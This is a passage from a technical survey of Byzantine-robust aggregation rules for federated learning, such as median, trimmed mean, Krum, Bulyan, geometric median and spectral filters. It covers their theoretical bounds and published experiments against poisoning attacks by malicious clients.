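where $\ell$ is a logarithm involving the total amount of data and the size of the parameter space. As long as $\ell$ is at least 1, a round needs more than $4d$ clients even with no attackers. A model with a thousand parameters would need over 4,000 clients per round, and no neural network in use comes anywhere near satisfying the condition. With $S = 480$, the skewness term alone would also call for more than 200,000 examples per client, although that figure says more about how loose the bound of 480 is than about real gradients. The trimmed mean's theorem asks only that $f \le \hat f$ and that $\hat f$ stay clearly below $n/2$, but its error bound contains $d$ as a direct factor. Both theorems are therefore useful for how the error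 scales with $f$, $n$ and $s$, and neither certifies a particular deep network.

For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, Yin and colleagues bound the excess loss by a multiple of $\Delta$. For non-convex losses, including those of neural networks, they show that at least one model produced during training has a gradient with norm at most $\sqrt2\,\Delta$.

A small gradient can also occur at a saddle point. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2019) shows that Byzantine clients can cancel the weak slope leading away from a saddle point, so that training stops at what looks like a minimum, even when the server uses a robust rule. Small random perturbations normally free gradient descent from saddle points, but the attackers can defeat those as well. The paper proposes using larger perturbations over several attempts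 and checking whether the model has moved far enough to have escaped. This adds another procedure to training, and someone has to choose the perturbation sizes.

### The handwritten-digit tests

Yin and colleagues tested both rules on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. They divided the images at random among 40 machines, 1,500 each, and trained a logistic regression model. Two of the machines were Byzantine. They replaced every label $y$ with $9-y$, so that a 0 became a 9, and then computed their gradients as usual from the false labels. In a second test, ten machines trained a convolutional neural network, and one of them changed its labels in the same way.

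They also tested a version with a single round of communication. Each machine trained a logistic regression model to completion on its own data and sent it to the server, which took the coordinate-wise median of the models. The Byzantine machine trained on random labels. For quadratic losses, they prove that the single-round version achieves the same error rate as the median with many rounds.

| Test accuracy (%) | Mean, no attack | Mean, attacked | Median, attacked | Trimmed mean, attacked |
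|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 2 of 40 Byzantine | 88.0 | 76.8 | 87.2 | 86.9 |
| Neural network, 1 of 10 Byzantine | 94.3 | 77.3 | 87.4 | 90.7 |
| Logistic regression in one round, 1 of 10 Byzantine | 91.8 | 83.7 | 89.0 | not tested |

In the 40-machine test, both rules recovered nearly all of the 11 points that the mean lost under attack, and the 0.3-point difference between them is too small to rank them. Both did worse on the neural network, where the trimmed mean scored 3.6 points below the mean without attackers and the median scored 6.9 below. The likely reason is noise, because each machine computed its gradient on a random tenth of its data, and with ten machines the trimmed mean averages eight values per parameter while the median averages only two.

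These figures cannot show how much of the 6.9 points is due to the attack, because Yin and colleagues did not run the median or the trimmed mean without attackers. The 6.9 points therefore combine the damage from the false labels with the loss from using a noisier estimator. The images were also divided randomly, which gives every machine the same mix of digits, as the theorems assume. The attackers did not adapt to the rule, for instance by hiding harmful values within the ordinary spread of honest ones.

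### The price of working one coordinate at a time

The error rates above leave out $d$, which matters for a large model. Suppose a model has 10,000 parameters, honest entries vary independently with standard deviation 1, and 10% of the clients are Byzantine. As before, the attackers can shift the median of each parameter by 0.14. Together, these shifts form a vector of length $0.14\sqrt{10{,}000} = 14$.

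A rule that examined whole vectors could avoid most of this error. Suppose every attacker lowers each entry by 2. For any one parameter this looks ordinary, since about one honest client in 44 is at least that low. But if the server adds up all the entries of an update and divides by $\sqrt d = 100$, the results for honest clients again have standard deviation 1, while each attacker's result is lower by 200. A rule that sorts each parameter separately can't detect this difference because it never combines the entries of an update.

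Zhu and colleagues report that if honest updates have variance at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean can have an error of at least order $\sigma\sqrt{(f/n)\,d}$. Under the same assumption, the best achievable error due to attackers doesn't grow with $d$. They point out that the bound in the 2018 paper seems to avoid this growth only because it is stated in terms of $V$, the total standard deviation over all parameters, which is $\sigma\sqrt d$ for independent entries.

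Yin and colleagues had acknowledged that their rates might not have the optimal dependence on the dimension. Their 2019 paper gives the term due to the attackers as $(f/n)\sqrt d/\sqrt s$ for the median and $(f/n)\,d/\sqrt s$ for the trimmed mean. The corresponding term in the lower bound is $(f/n)/\sqrt s$. Zhu and colleagues list the same rate for both rules, so the larger factor for the trimmed mean may be an artifact of the proof.

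Published bounds on $\kappa^\star$ for these two rules do not contain $d$, because squared errors and squared spreads both add up over parameters, so a bound on their ratio that holds for each parameter also holds for the whole vector. In the example, the error of 14 is 0.14 times the typical distance of an honest update from the average, which is 100. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness* (Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) defines robustness with unsquared distances, which do not add up in this way, and its coefficient for the coordinate-wise median contains a factor of $\sqrt d$.

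How much coordinate-wise rules lose in practice depends on how honest updates vary. If the variation is spread evenly over all parameters, they lose the full factor of $\sqrt d$, which is 1,000 for a model with a million parameters. If most of the variation lies in a few directions, $V$ is not much larger than $\sigma$, and they lose little.

Sorting each parameter separately can also produce an update that is not a weighted average of the clients' updates. Suppose three honest clients send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Two of the three values in each coordinate are zero, so the median is (0, 0, 0), and the model does not change even though every client found something to improve. The mean would be (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). No weighted average of these updates could equal the median, because the entries of any such average add up to 1.

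*Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (2026) also uses sets of three points to show that the coordinate-wise median can fall outside a convex set that contains all its inputs. The median still preserves some constraints. For example, if the first entry is at most the second in every update, the same is true of the median.

Language models produce many such zeros because clients send zero updates for parameters tied to words they didn't type. If fewer than half the clients in a round typed a word, the median update for its parameters is zero, and the model learns nothing about them from that round. The trimmed mean has a milder form of this problem, since trimming can remove every nonzero update for a word that at most $\hat f$ clients typed. For example, a server that trims 10 of 100 values at each end would discard the updates for a name that ten people use, along with anything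 ten attackers might have sent about it.

### How much to trim

Unlike the median, the trimmed mean needs an estimate $\hat f$ of $f$ before training starts. If the estimate is too low, the attackers can make the result as bad as they like, because some of their values can survive the trimming. For example, if a second attacker replaces the fourth honest client in the opening example and also sends (−50, 60), the first coordinates are −50, −50, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. Trimming one value at each end leaves −50, 0.8 and 1.0, with a mean of −16.1, whereas the median of all five values is 0.8.

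Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, analysed both kinds of mistake for federated training with several local steps. If $\hat f < f$, a rule designed for $\hat f$ attackers can have unlimited error, and they construct a case in which the loss grows without bound for any starting point and any constant step size. If $\hat f \ge f$, the error stays finite, but the coefficient is at least

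$$\frac{\hat f}{n-f-\hat f},$$

and some rule comes within a constant factor of this. The expression grows with $\hat f$ even when $f$ is zero.

The penalty follows from the argument that gives the minimum of $\kappa^\star$, with $\hat f$ in place of $f$. If nine of 16 honest clients send 0 and the other seven send 1, a rule with $\hat f = 7$ must return 0, although the honest mean is 0.44. The squared error is 7/9 of the honest variance, as the formula gives for $n=16$, $f=0$ and $\hat f=7$.

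Chen and colleagues then trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 16 clients and every trimming level from 0 to 7. In half the runs, four clients were Byzantine and sent random noise. The table gives accuracy in per cent for clients with very different mixes of classes and for clients with similar mixes. Random guessing would score 10%.

| Trimmed at each end | No attackers, different data | No attackers, similar data | Four attackers, different data | Four attackers, similar data |
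|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (mean) | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 62.3 | 79.5 | 12.9 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 53.0 | 79.6 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 5 | 47.3 | 77.7 | 49.8 | 75.8 |
| 6 | 45.3 | 77.9 | 47.7 | 74.4 |
| 7 (median) | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

With 16 clients, trimming seven values at each end leaves the two in the middle, so the last row is the coordinate-wise median. This row provides the comparison missing from the MNIST tests. With no attackers, replacing the mean with the median lowered the score by 2.4 points when clients had similar data and by 22 points when their data differed.

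When clients held similar data, underestimating the number of attackers by one cut accuracy from 75.8% to 25.7%, because the server trimmed three values from each end instead of four. Corrupting a small share of the parameters was enough to cause this drop. The attackers' noise was equally likely to be positive or negative, so an attacker's value got through only where all four fell on the same side of the honest values, which should happen for about one parameter in eight.

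When clients had similar data, trimming seven values instead of four lost less than two points under attack, so it is better for an operator in this position to overestimate the number of attackers. When clients had very different data, every option had a serious drawback. Trimming four values lost 17 points even when no one attacked.

With very different data across clients and four values trimmed, the model in the table was more accurate with four attackers (54.6%) than with none (48.5%), although the formula's lower bound on the error is higher when attackers are present. This is probably because the attackers sent random noise, and their extreme values were trimmed in place of honest clients' values. Random noise is a weak attack. An attacker who sent less extreme values would leave the honest clients' values to be trimmed and would still bias the result, so the accuracies under attack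 would probably be lower against a capable adversary.

A trimming level that was safe at the start of a round can fail when clients drop out. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that the trimmed mean's robustness depends on the relationship between the number of attackers, the number of values trimmed and the number of clients present. Suppose a server selects 20 clients, four of them Byzantine, and trims 20% of the values at each end. If eight honest clients disconnect, the server trims only two values at each end of the remaining twelve, so two attackers' values can enter the average. Trimming a fixed four values at each end would still be safe, but it would leave only four to average, and none if only eight clients remained. The median would still work with twelve clients because the four attackers are a minority,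 but its error would be larger because they now make up a third of the clients instead of a fifth.

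## Krum, Bulyan, the geometric median and spectral filters

Krum, the geometric median and spectral filters compare whole updates by distance or direction, so they can detect some attacks missed by rules that sort each parameter separately. They usually need more computation than sorting. Comparing distances can also miss a large difference in one parameter, because two updates with many parameters can differ greatly in one and still be close overall.

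### Krum

The simplest distance-based rule would output the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Blanchard and colleagues pointed out that this rule fails against two colluding clients. Suppose eight honest clients each send 1. One Byzantine client sends 1,001 as a decoy, and the other sends 112.1, which is the mean of all ten numbers. The mean of a set of points has the smallest total squared distance to them, so the server chooses 112.1. A larger decoy would move the result further from 1.

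A safer rule would search every group of $n-f$ updates for the most tightly packed one. With 100 clients, 20 of them Byzantine, there are about $5 \times 10^{20}$ such groups. Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues named after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire, has a similar effect at a much lower cost because it ignores each update's most distant neighbours:

1. Compute the squared distance between every pair of updates.
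2. For each update, add up the squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours. The sum is the update's score.
3. Output the update with the lowest score.

With ten clients, two of them Byzantine, each update's score is based on its distances to its six nearest neighbours. The update of 112.1 is about 111 away from each of those six, whereas every honest update is identical to seven others and has a score of zero, so the decoy no longer affects the choice.

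Krum requires $n > 2f+2$, which guarantees that at least one of an update's $n-f-2$ neighbours is honest even if $f$ of them are Byzantine. A server with 20 clients can tolerate up to eight attackers, and a consortium of ten hospitals can tolerate three. The running time is of order $n^2(d + \log n)$, nearly all of it spent computing distances between updates. With 100 clients, the server must compare 4,950 pairs of updates over all $d$ parameters in each round, and with 1,000 clients it must compare almost half a million.

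Papers differ on the number of neighbours. Bareilles and colleagues use the $n-f$ updates nearest to each update, including the update itself, so they count $n-f-1$ others, one more than the 2017 paper does. They treat the two versions as the same rule, but the extra neighbour can change the output. The table gives both scores for the five clients from the previous section, where the last client is Byzantine and $f=1$.

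| Update | Score with two neighbours (2017) | Score with three neighbours (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 2.0) | 0.07 | **0.15** |
| (1.2, 1.8) | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| (0.8, 2.1) | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| (1.1, 1.9) | **0.04** | 0.17 |
| (−50, 60) | 11,898 | 17,885 |

The 2017 version outputs (1.1, 1.9) and the 2026 version outputs (1.0, 2.0). The difference hardly matters here because both are honest updates close to the honest average, but two libraries described as implementing Krum may produce different models.

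Blanchard and colleagues' proof for Krum requires the random error in an honest gradient to stay below a limit that tightens as clients join. If a fifth of the clients are Byzantine, the limit falls from about a tenth of the gradient's length with 20 clients to about a thirty-sixth with 100. This tightening reflects the proof more than Krum itself, and the 2017 paper leaves open whether a better proof could avoid it.

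The bounds on $\kappa^\star$, the largest possible ratio of a rule's squared error to the variance of the honest updates, have no such problem:

$$\frac{n-2}{n-2f+2} \;\le\; \kappa^\star(\text{Krum}) \;\le\; (\sqrt2+1)^2\,\frac{n-f}{n-2f},$$

where the lower bound is for even $n$. With $n=20$ and $f=4$, the coefficient lies between about 1.3 and 7.8. The best earlier upper bound was 8.

The lower bound comes from an example in which the attackers send only a value that some honest clients also send. Of sixteen honest clients, nine send 1 and seven send 0. The four Byzantine clients also send 0, which makes 0 the majority value, eleven to nine, and Krum outputs 0. The honest average is 9/16, or 0.56, so the squared error is 1.29 times the honest variance.

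Bareilles and colleagues derive the upper bound from two facts. First, the winning update's score, divided by the number of neighbours, can't exceed the average for honest updates, which is at most twice the honest variance. Second, at least $n-2f$ of the $n-f$ updates nearest to the winner must be honest. The winner is therefore close to many honest updates and can't be far from their average. The 2017 version uses one neighbour fewer, so the same argument gives a bound of about 8.5 instead of 7.8.

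When $f/n$ is close to zero, the lower bound is close to 1. With 100 clients and one attacker, it is 0.98, although no general argument rules out a coefficient of about 0.01. The bound is this high because Krum outputs one client's update and discards the other 99. Even without attackers, that update keeps the noise that averaging would have cancelled.

### Multi-Krum

Multi-Krum reduces this noise by averaging the $m$ updates with the best scores. In Blanchard and colleagues' version, the server runs Krum, sets the selected update aside, and repeats this on the rest until it has $m$ updates. This takes $m$ times as long as Krum and requires $n-m > 2f+2$, so with 20 clients and four attackers the server can average at most nine updates. They also mention a faster alternative, scoring all the updates once and averaging the best $m$, but leave its resilience as an open problem.

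Bareilles and colleagues' proof that Multi-Krum is robust covers the cheaper version. For any $m$ up to $n-f$, their upper bound is

$$\kappa^\star \;\le\; \frac{n-f}{n-2f}\,\min\left\{(\sqrt2+1)^2,\;\left(\frac{\sqrt{n-2f}+\sqrt{2f}}{\sqrt m}+\frac{f}{m}\right)^2\right\}.$$

With 20 clients, four of them Byzantine, the bound stays at Krum's 7.8 until $m$ reaches ten and then falls to 4.4 at $m=16$.

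The lower bound at $m=16$ is $4f/(n-2f)$, or about 1.3. Suppose four clients send −1, twelve send 0 and four send 0.99. The server has to drop four updates, and it drops the −1s because they are slightly further from the zeros. It returns about 0.25. If the attackers sent the 0.99s, the honest average was −0.25, so the error is about 0.5. The attackers have replaced four honest updates with their own, which causes twice the error that only getting those updates excluded would have caused.

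The ranges 1.3 to 7.8 for Krum and 1.3 to 4.4 for Multi-Krum overlap, so they don't prove that Multi-Krum is more robust. The ranges would still overlap with more clients, because Multi-Krum's upper bound is always at least $n/(n-2f)$ and Krum's lower bound is always below that. The case for Multi-Krum is mostly practical. Bareilles and colleagues cite several experimental comparisons, including those in the original Krum paper, in which Multi-Krum trained faster and withstood attacks better. If sixteen honest updates have independent random errors, averaging them cuts the error variance to a sixteenth, and Krum gets none of this benefit.

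### Bulyan and the single bad coordinate

A squared distance sums the squared differences over all parameters, so an attacker can match the honest clients on almost every parameter and differ greatly on one. Suppose again that a model has 10,000 parameters and that honest entries vary independently with standard deviation 1. Two honest updates then have a squared distance of about 20,000, because each entry contributes about 2. An attacker sends the honest mean with 100 added to the first entry. Its squared distance to an honest update is also about 20,000, with about 10,000 from the honest client's noise and 10,000 from the added 100.

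If four attackers among 20 clients all send this vector, Krum selects it. Each attacker has three neighbours at distance zero and eleven honest neighbours, for a score of about 220,000, which is lower than the score of about 280,000 that an honest client gets from its fourteen neighbours. The first parameter then moves 100 standard deviations away from the honest clients' values. The coordinate-wise median would have shifted it by only about 0.3 standard deviations.

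This is consistent with the bound on $\kappa^\star$. The squared error and the honest variance are both 10,000, so their ratio is 1, well under 7.8. The coefficient limits the total error but not how much of it falls on one parameter. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, showed that the error an attacker can place on one parameter grows with $\sqrt d$, and that the attacker can use it to steer a neural network towards a useless model even though training converges.

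Their remedy, Bulyan, follows a distance-based selection with a trimming step for each parameter:

1. Run Krum, move the winner to a selected set, and repeat on the remaining updates until the set has $n-2f$ members.
2. For each parameter, find the median of the selected values, keep the $n-4f$ values closest to it, and average them.

With 20 clients and $f=4$, the server selects twelve updates and averages four values per parameter. All four attackers may be among the twelve. In that case, the server has eight honest values near zero and four values near 100 for the first parameter. The median lies among the honest values, and so do the four values closest to it, so the average excludes the values near 100.

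Bulyan stops selecting at $n-2f$ updates because the last run of Krum then has $2f+1$ to choose from, the smallest number that guarantees an honest majority. It discards $2f$ updates in the selection and another $2f$ values for every parameter, so $n$ must exceed $4f$. The 2018 paper requires $n \ge 4f+3$, which leaves at least $2f+3$ updates in the selected set, Krum's own minimum, and at least three values to average for each parameter. With twenty clients, Bulyan tolerates at most four attackers, compared with eight for Krum, and with ten hospitals it tolerates only one.

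Bulyan keeps the error in each parameter roughly within the ordinary spread of honest values, but small errors across all $d$ parameters can still add up to a vector whose length grows with $\sqrt d$, as with the coordinate-wise median.

If the server computes all the distances once and reuses them in every run of Krum, the part of Bulyan's running time that depends on $d$ is of order $n^2d$. In practice, Bulyan can be far slower. Zhu and colleagues left it out of a test with 1,000 clients, 200 of them Byzantine, because it would have taken about 200 hours per round. It was probably this slow because the implementation recomputed the distances for each of the 600 selections.

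### The geometric median

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the updates:

$$g \;=\; \arg\min_{v}\; \sum_{i=1}^n \|v-u_i\|.$$

For a single parameter, the geometric median is the ordinary median. Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, notes that it is unique unless the updates all lie on one line and their number is even. Unlike the coordinate-wise median, it is always a weighted average of the updates. For example, the updates (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) have a coordinate-wise median of (0, 0, 0) and a geometric median of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

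It is robust because the distances are not squared. Unless $g$ coincides with one of the updates, it satisfies

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{u_i-g}{\|u_i-g\|} = 0.$$

Each term has length 1, so every client in effect pulls $g$ toward its update with the same force, however long the vector it sends. If $g$ were very far from the honest updates, all $n-f$ of them would pull it back in nearly the same direction, and $f$ attackers could not counter that pull as long as $f < n/2$.

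The triangle inequality turns this into a bound. Let $\bar u$ be the honest average and $D$ its distance from $g$. Compared with $\bar u$, the point $g$ can be closer to each attacker by at most $D$. For an honest client $i$, it is further away by at least $D - 2\|u_i-\bar u\|$. The total distance from $g$ can't exceed the total distance from $\bar u$, so

$$(n-2f)\,D \;\le\; 2\sum_{i\ \text{honest}}\|u_i-\bar u\|.$$

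The average distance of honest updates from $\bar u$ is at most the square root of their variance. This gives $\kappa^\star \le 4\left(\frac{n-f}{n-2f}\right)^2$, or 7.1 for 20 clients, four of them attackers. The example with eleven zeros and nine ones also applies, since their geometric median is 0. The coefficient is therefore between about 1.3 and 7.1, nearly the same range as for Krum.

No formula gives the geometric median directly, but the balance condition above suggests a way to approach it. Solving it for the $g$ in the numerator makes $g$ a weighted average in which each update's weight is one divided by its distance from $g$. Endre Weiszfeld's method, from 1937, starts from a guess $v$, such as the mean, and repeatedly replaces it with

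$$v_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sum_i u_i/\|u_i-v\|}{\sum_i 1/\|u_i-v\|}.$$

For the five clients in the earlier table, the mean is 15.5 away from the honest average. One step reduces the distance to 4.6, a second to 1.2 and a third to 0.3. The method eventually reaches (1.0, 2.0), which is one of the honest updates.

The formula divides by zero if $v$ equals one of the updates. RFA, which Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui proposed in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2019), prevents this by replacing any distance below a small constant with that constant. The server runs a few such steps per round, each taking time of order $nd$. Every step is a weighted average, so RFA can also work under encryption. This is much harder for Krum because it compares updates pairwise.

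RFA multiplies each weight by the client's share of the examples, as FedAvg does, so it is again vulnerable to false example counts. If one update has more than half of the total weight, the weighted geometric median equals that update, so an attacker who claims most of the examples controls the result.

The geometric median also loses accuracy as $d$ grows. In the example with 10,000 independent parameters, an honest update lies about 100 from the centre, mostly in a direction unrelated to the attack. Suppose 10% of a large number of clients are Byzantine and all pull in one direction. If $g$ has moved a distance $D$ in that direction, each honest client pulls it back with a force of only $D/\sqrt{D^2+100^2}$. The forces balance when this equals 1/9, at $D \approx 11$. The attack could move the coordinate-wise median by 14, so comparing whole vectors reduced the error only a little. Zhu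 and colleagues report that the geometric median's worst-case error can grow with $\sqrt d$, as it does for the coordinate-wise rules.

Hoang proved that when linear or logistic regression is trained with the geometric median, an attacker can make any model a stopping point of training. This requires the model to have enough parameters for the given share of poisoned data.

### Spectral filters

To move the mean, attackers have to increase the variance of the updates. If 10 of 100 clients move the mean by 1 in some direction, their updates must lie an average of 10 from the honest average in that direction, which adds about 9 to the variance along it. In general, moving the mean by $\delta$ adds about $\delta^2 n/f$. If no direction has a large variance, the attackers can't have moved the mean far.

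A spectral filter therefore looks for the direction of greatest variance and removes updates that lie far out along it. Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, describe a standard version:

1. Compute the mean of the updates and their covariance matrix, a $d \times d$ table of how the parameters vary together. Its top eigenvector is the direction of greatest variance, and its top eigenvalue is the variance in that direction.
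2. If the eigenvalue is below a threshold, output the mean and stop.
3. Otherwise, measure how far each update lies from the mean along the eigenvector. Remove each update with a probability equal to its distance divided by the largest distance.
4. Repeat with the remaining updates, for at most $2f$ passes.

The server always removes the furthest update. It has to recompute the direction in each pass because the attackers may have placed their updates in several unrelated directions. It will also remove some honest updates, but this does little harm as long as the honest average doesn't depend heavily on a few clients.

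In the earlier example, where 10% of the clients lower each of 10,000 entries by 2, the attackers raise the variance along their shared direction from about 1 to about 3,600. The filter finds this direction without prior knowledge of the attack.

Zhu and colleagues show that filters remove a factor of $\sqrt d$ from the attackers' contribution to the final error. If the gradient on a single example has variance at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, that contribution falls from order $\sigma\sqrt{fd/(ns)}$ for the coordinate-wise rules to $\sigma\sqrt{f/(ns)}$ for a filter. One of their filters works for any $f<n/2$, but its bound on ordinary sampling error is larger than necessary. Another choice of threshold nearly removes that excess, but they could not show that it tolerates as many attackers. Whether one efficient rule can have both properties is an open question.

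The benefit depends on having many clients, because a small sample always varies a lot in some direction by chance. With 10,000 independent parameters of variance 1, the greatest variance in any direction is about 4 among 10,000 honest updates, but about 120 among 100. An attacker can hide malicious updates in this variation. With 100 clients, a filter can therefore guarantee only an error of the order of $\sqrt{120}$, or about 11, which is hardly better than the coordinate-wise median's 14.

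The covariance matrix makes the standard version impractical. For a small network with 262,000 parameters, the matrix has almost 70 billion entries and needs about 275 gigabytes. Finding the top eigenvector exactly takes time of order $d^3$ in each pass. Zhu and colleagues therefore split the model into pieces of 1,000 parameters and filtered each piece separately. Attackers can then cause the maximum permitted error in all 263 pieces at once, which multiplies the total error by up to $\sqrt{263}$, or about 16.

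When there are far fewer clients than parameters, the server can use standard linear algebra to find the same direction without the covariance matrix, from the $n \times n$ matrix of inner products between updates after subtracting their mean. This takes about as much computation as Krum's distances, so $d^3$ greatly overstates the computation needed for a round with a few hundred clients.

Lee and colleagues' own method, RandEigen, also avoids the large matrix. The server multiplies each update by a random matrix that shortens it to about $100 \ln d$ numbers while roughly preserving distances, then searches for the direction of greatest variance among these short vectors. When it removes a short vector, it also removes the corresponding update, and at the end it averages the full updates that remain. This takes time of order $nd\log d$, which grows more slowly with $n$ than the time to compare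 all pairs, but the constant is large. For a model with 262,000 parameters, the short vectors have about 1,250 entries, so with 100 clients, computing the inner products between all pairs of updates would take fewer operations.

RandEigen also does not need the variance threshold, which an operator would have to estimate from clean updates. Zhu and colleagues had to set this threshold by hand, using $10^{-5}$ for most attacks and $10^{-4}$ for another. RandEigen instead stops when the largest variance barely changes from one pass to the next, after $2f$ passes, or when $n-5f$ or fewer updates remain. It still requires $f$ as an input.

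Lee and colleagues tested RandEigen with 100 clients, 20 of them Byzantine, on handwritten digits. Under HiDRA, an attack designed against filters that work piece by piece, the model reached 9.8% accuracy with such a filter, no better than guessing, and 93.4% with RandEigen. Without an attack, it reached 94.5% with either RandEigen or the plain mean. RandEigen took about 2.5 seconds per round, the piecewise filter about 37, and the mean less than a hundredth of a second. HiDRA exploits both the piecewise filter's division into pieces and its fixed threshold, so the result doesn't show how RandEigen would do against an attack designed for its own stopping rule.

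The theorem behind RandEigen covers much less than the experiment. It requires $f \le n/12$, which allows one attacker among 20 clients or eight among 100. At that limit, it bounds the expected error by about 116 times the square root of the largest variance of the honest updates. The factor doesn't grow with $d$, but it rises as $f$ shrinks and reaches about 900 when 1% of clients are Byzantine. Fewer attackers can't do more damage, so the bound is loose.

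Huang, Shao and Baluta (2025), in the independent study *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning*, fine-tuned language models with 30 clients and used RandEigen to filter out those with machine-generated text. About half of the clients it removed had clean data. RandEigen raised the evaluation loss by at most 0.34%, but this average doesn't show whether the model became worse for the excluded clients.

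### Comparison of the rules

Setting $f$ too low is as dangerous for Krum as it is for the trimmed mean. Suppose sixteen honest clients send 0, three attackers send 1,000 and a fourth attacker sends 100, but the operator has set Krum's $f$ to 1. Each score then covers 17 neighbours, so every honest client's score includes at least one of the attackers at 1,000. The attacker at 100 scores 970,000 and each honest client scores 1,010,000. Krum selects the lowest score and outputs 100, and the attackers could move the output as far as they liked by sending larger values. The two medians avoid this risk because they have no such setting.

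In the table, the number in brackets is the largest $f$ for 20 clients, and times leave out constants and most logarithms.

| Rule | Idea | Largest $f$ | Time per round | Needs $f$? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | Take the middle value of each parameter | $f < n/2$ (9) | $nd$ | No |
| Trimmed mean | Drop the extremes of each parameter and average the rest | $f < n/2$ (9) | $nd$ | Yes |
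| Krum (2017) | Output the update closest to its nearest neighbours | $2f+2 < n$ (8) | $n^2d$ | Yes |
| Multi-Krum, scored once | Average the $m$ updates with the best Krum scores | $f < n/2$ (9) | $n^2d$ | Yes |
| Bulyan | Select updates with Krum, then trim each parameter | $4f+3 \le n$ (4) | $n^2d$ if distances are stored | Yes |
| Geometric median (RFA) | Minimise the total distance to all updates | $f < n/2$ (9) | $nd$ per Weiszfeld step | No |
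| Spectral filter | Remove outliers along the direction of greatest variance | $f < n/2$ (9) | $d^3$ per pass, or $n^2d$ with inner products | Yes, and the honest variance |
| RandEigen | Filter on randomly shortened updates | $f \le n/12$ in theory (1) | $nd\log d$ | Yes |

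## Attacks within ordinary noise, and the answer from momentum and clipping

A robust rule's error can be as large as a fixed multiple of the spread of the honest updates, so its guarantee is useful mainly when honest clients nearly agree. In stochastic training they often don't, because each client computes its gradient on a small random batch of examples. Late in training, this noise is usually larger than the true gradient, a case that Blanchard and colleagues excluded by assumption in their proof for Krum. Two papers from 2019 showed how much damage attackers can do when the noise is this large.

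### Reversed gradients and small shifts

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, point out that gradient descent depends on the direction of the server's step. If the average of the honest gradients is short, the aggregation rule's output can be close to it and still point the opposite way.

In their example, three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two Byzantine clients send −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, which is an honest client's value and only 0.2 from the honest mean, but it moves the model in the wrong direction. The squared error is 0.04, or 1.5 times the honest variance. Even the best possible robustness coefficient allows this error, because with two attackers among five clients no rule can have a coefficient below $f/(n-2f) = 2$.

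Krum fails in a similar way. Six honest clients send values from 0 to 0.5, with a mean of 0.22, and three attackers all send −0.1. Krum outputs −0.1 because the attackers' values are identical and close to the lowest honest ones.

Xie and colleagues also prove a general result for the median when attackers make up just under half of the clients ($n = 2f+1$). If honest values for each parameter have a standard deviation of at least $\sigma$, attackers can reverse the expected median whenever every entry of the true gradient is smaller than

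$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n-f-1}}.$$

With 25 clients, 12 of them Byzantine, this is 0.29 standard deviations. The attackers make the smallest honest value the median. Whatever the distribution, that value must on average lie at least a certain distance below the mean, and the formula uses this minimum. If the honest values are normally distributed, the smallest of the 13 is about 1.7 standard deviations below the mean, so the attack works much earlier in training.

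Xie and colleagues accept the earlier theorems but argue that a bound on distance isn't enough. They propose requiring the expected output to have a non-negative inner product with the true gradient. Blanchard and colleagues' definition already required a positive inner product, so the criticism applies less to their definition than to the low noise needed to satisfy it.

In tests on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, the median failed against 12 attackers who sent reversed gradients, and training stalled even when they sent only zeros. Krum withstood large reversed gradients but failed against 11 attackers who sent small ones. Yin and colleagues' label-flipping test had not exposed the median's weakness. Xie and colleagues suggest that false labels probably produce values on both sides of the honest ones, which do much less harm than values all on one side.

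Those attackers controlled almost half of the clients. In *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) did serious damage with a fifth of the clients. Their attackers shift many parameters slightly, staying within the normal range of honest values. They don't need to see anyone else's updates. When all clients' data come from one distribution, the attackers can estimate the honest mean and spread from the data on the clients they control.

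To find out how large a shift must be to do damage, Baruch and colleagues first shifted every client's parameters with no defence. A shift of half a standard deviation cut CIFAR-10 accuracy from 59.6% to 28.4%. On handwritten digits, an easier task on which honest clients agree more closely, a shift of one standard deviation cut accuracy only from 96.1% to 82.4%.

They then made a fifth of 51 clients Byzantine and had them shift their CIFAR-10 parameters by one standard deviation. The reported drops must be relative to the original accuracy, since accuracy cannot fall 66 percentage points from 59.6%.

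| Rule | Reported drop | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean (values nearest the median) | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

The plain mean did best because it dilutes the shift with honest updates. Krum outputs a single update, so if it selects an attacker's, the model gets the whole shift. Krum tends to do so because the attackers' updates are identical, and having no distance between them lowers their scores. The same happens in the single-parameter attack that Bulyan was designed to stop. Even with 5% of clients Byzantine, Krum's accuracy dropped by a third. Bulyan can make matters worse by discarding honest updates in its first stage, which nearly doubles the attackers' share in the second.

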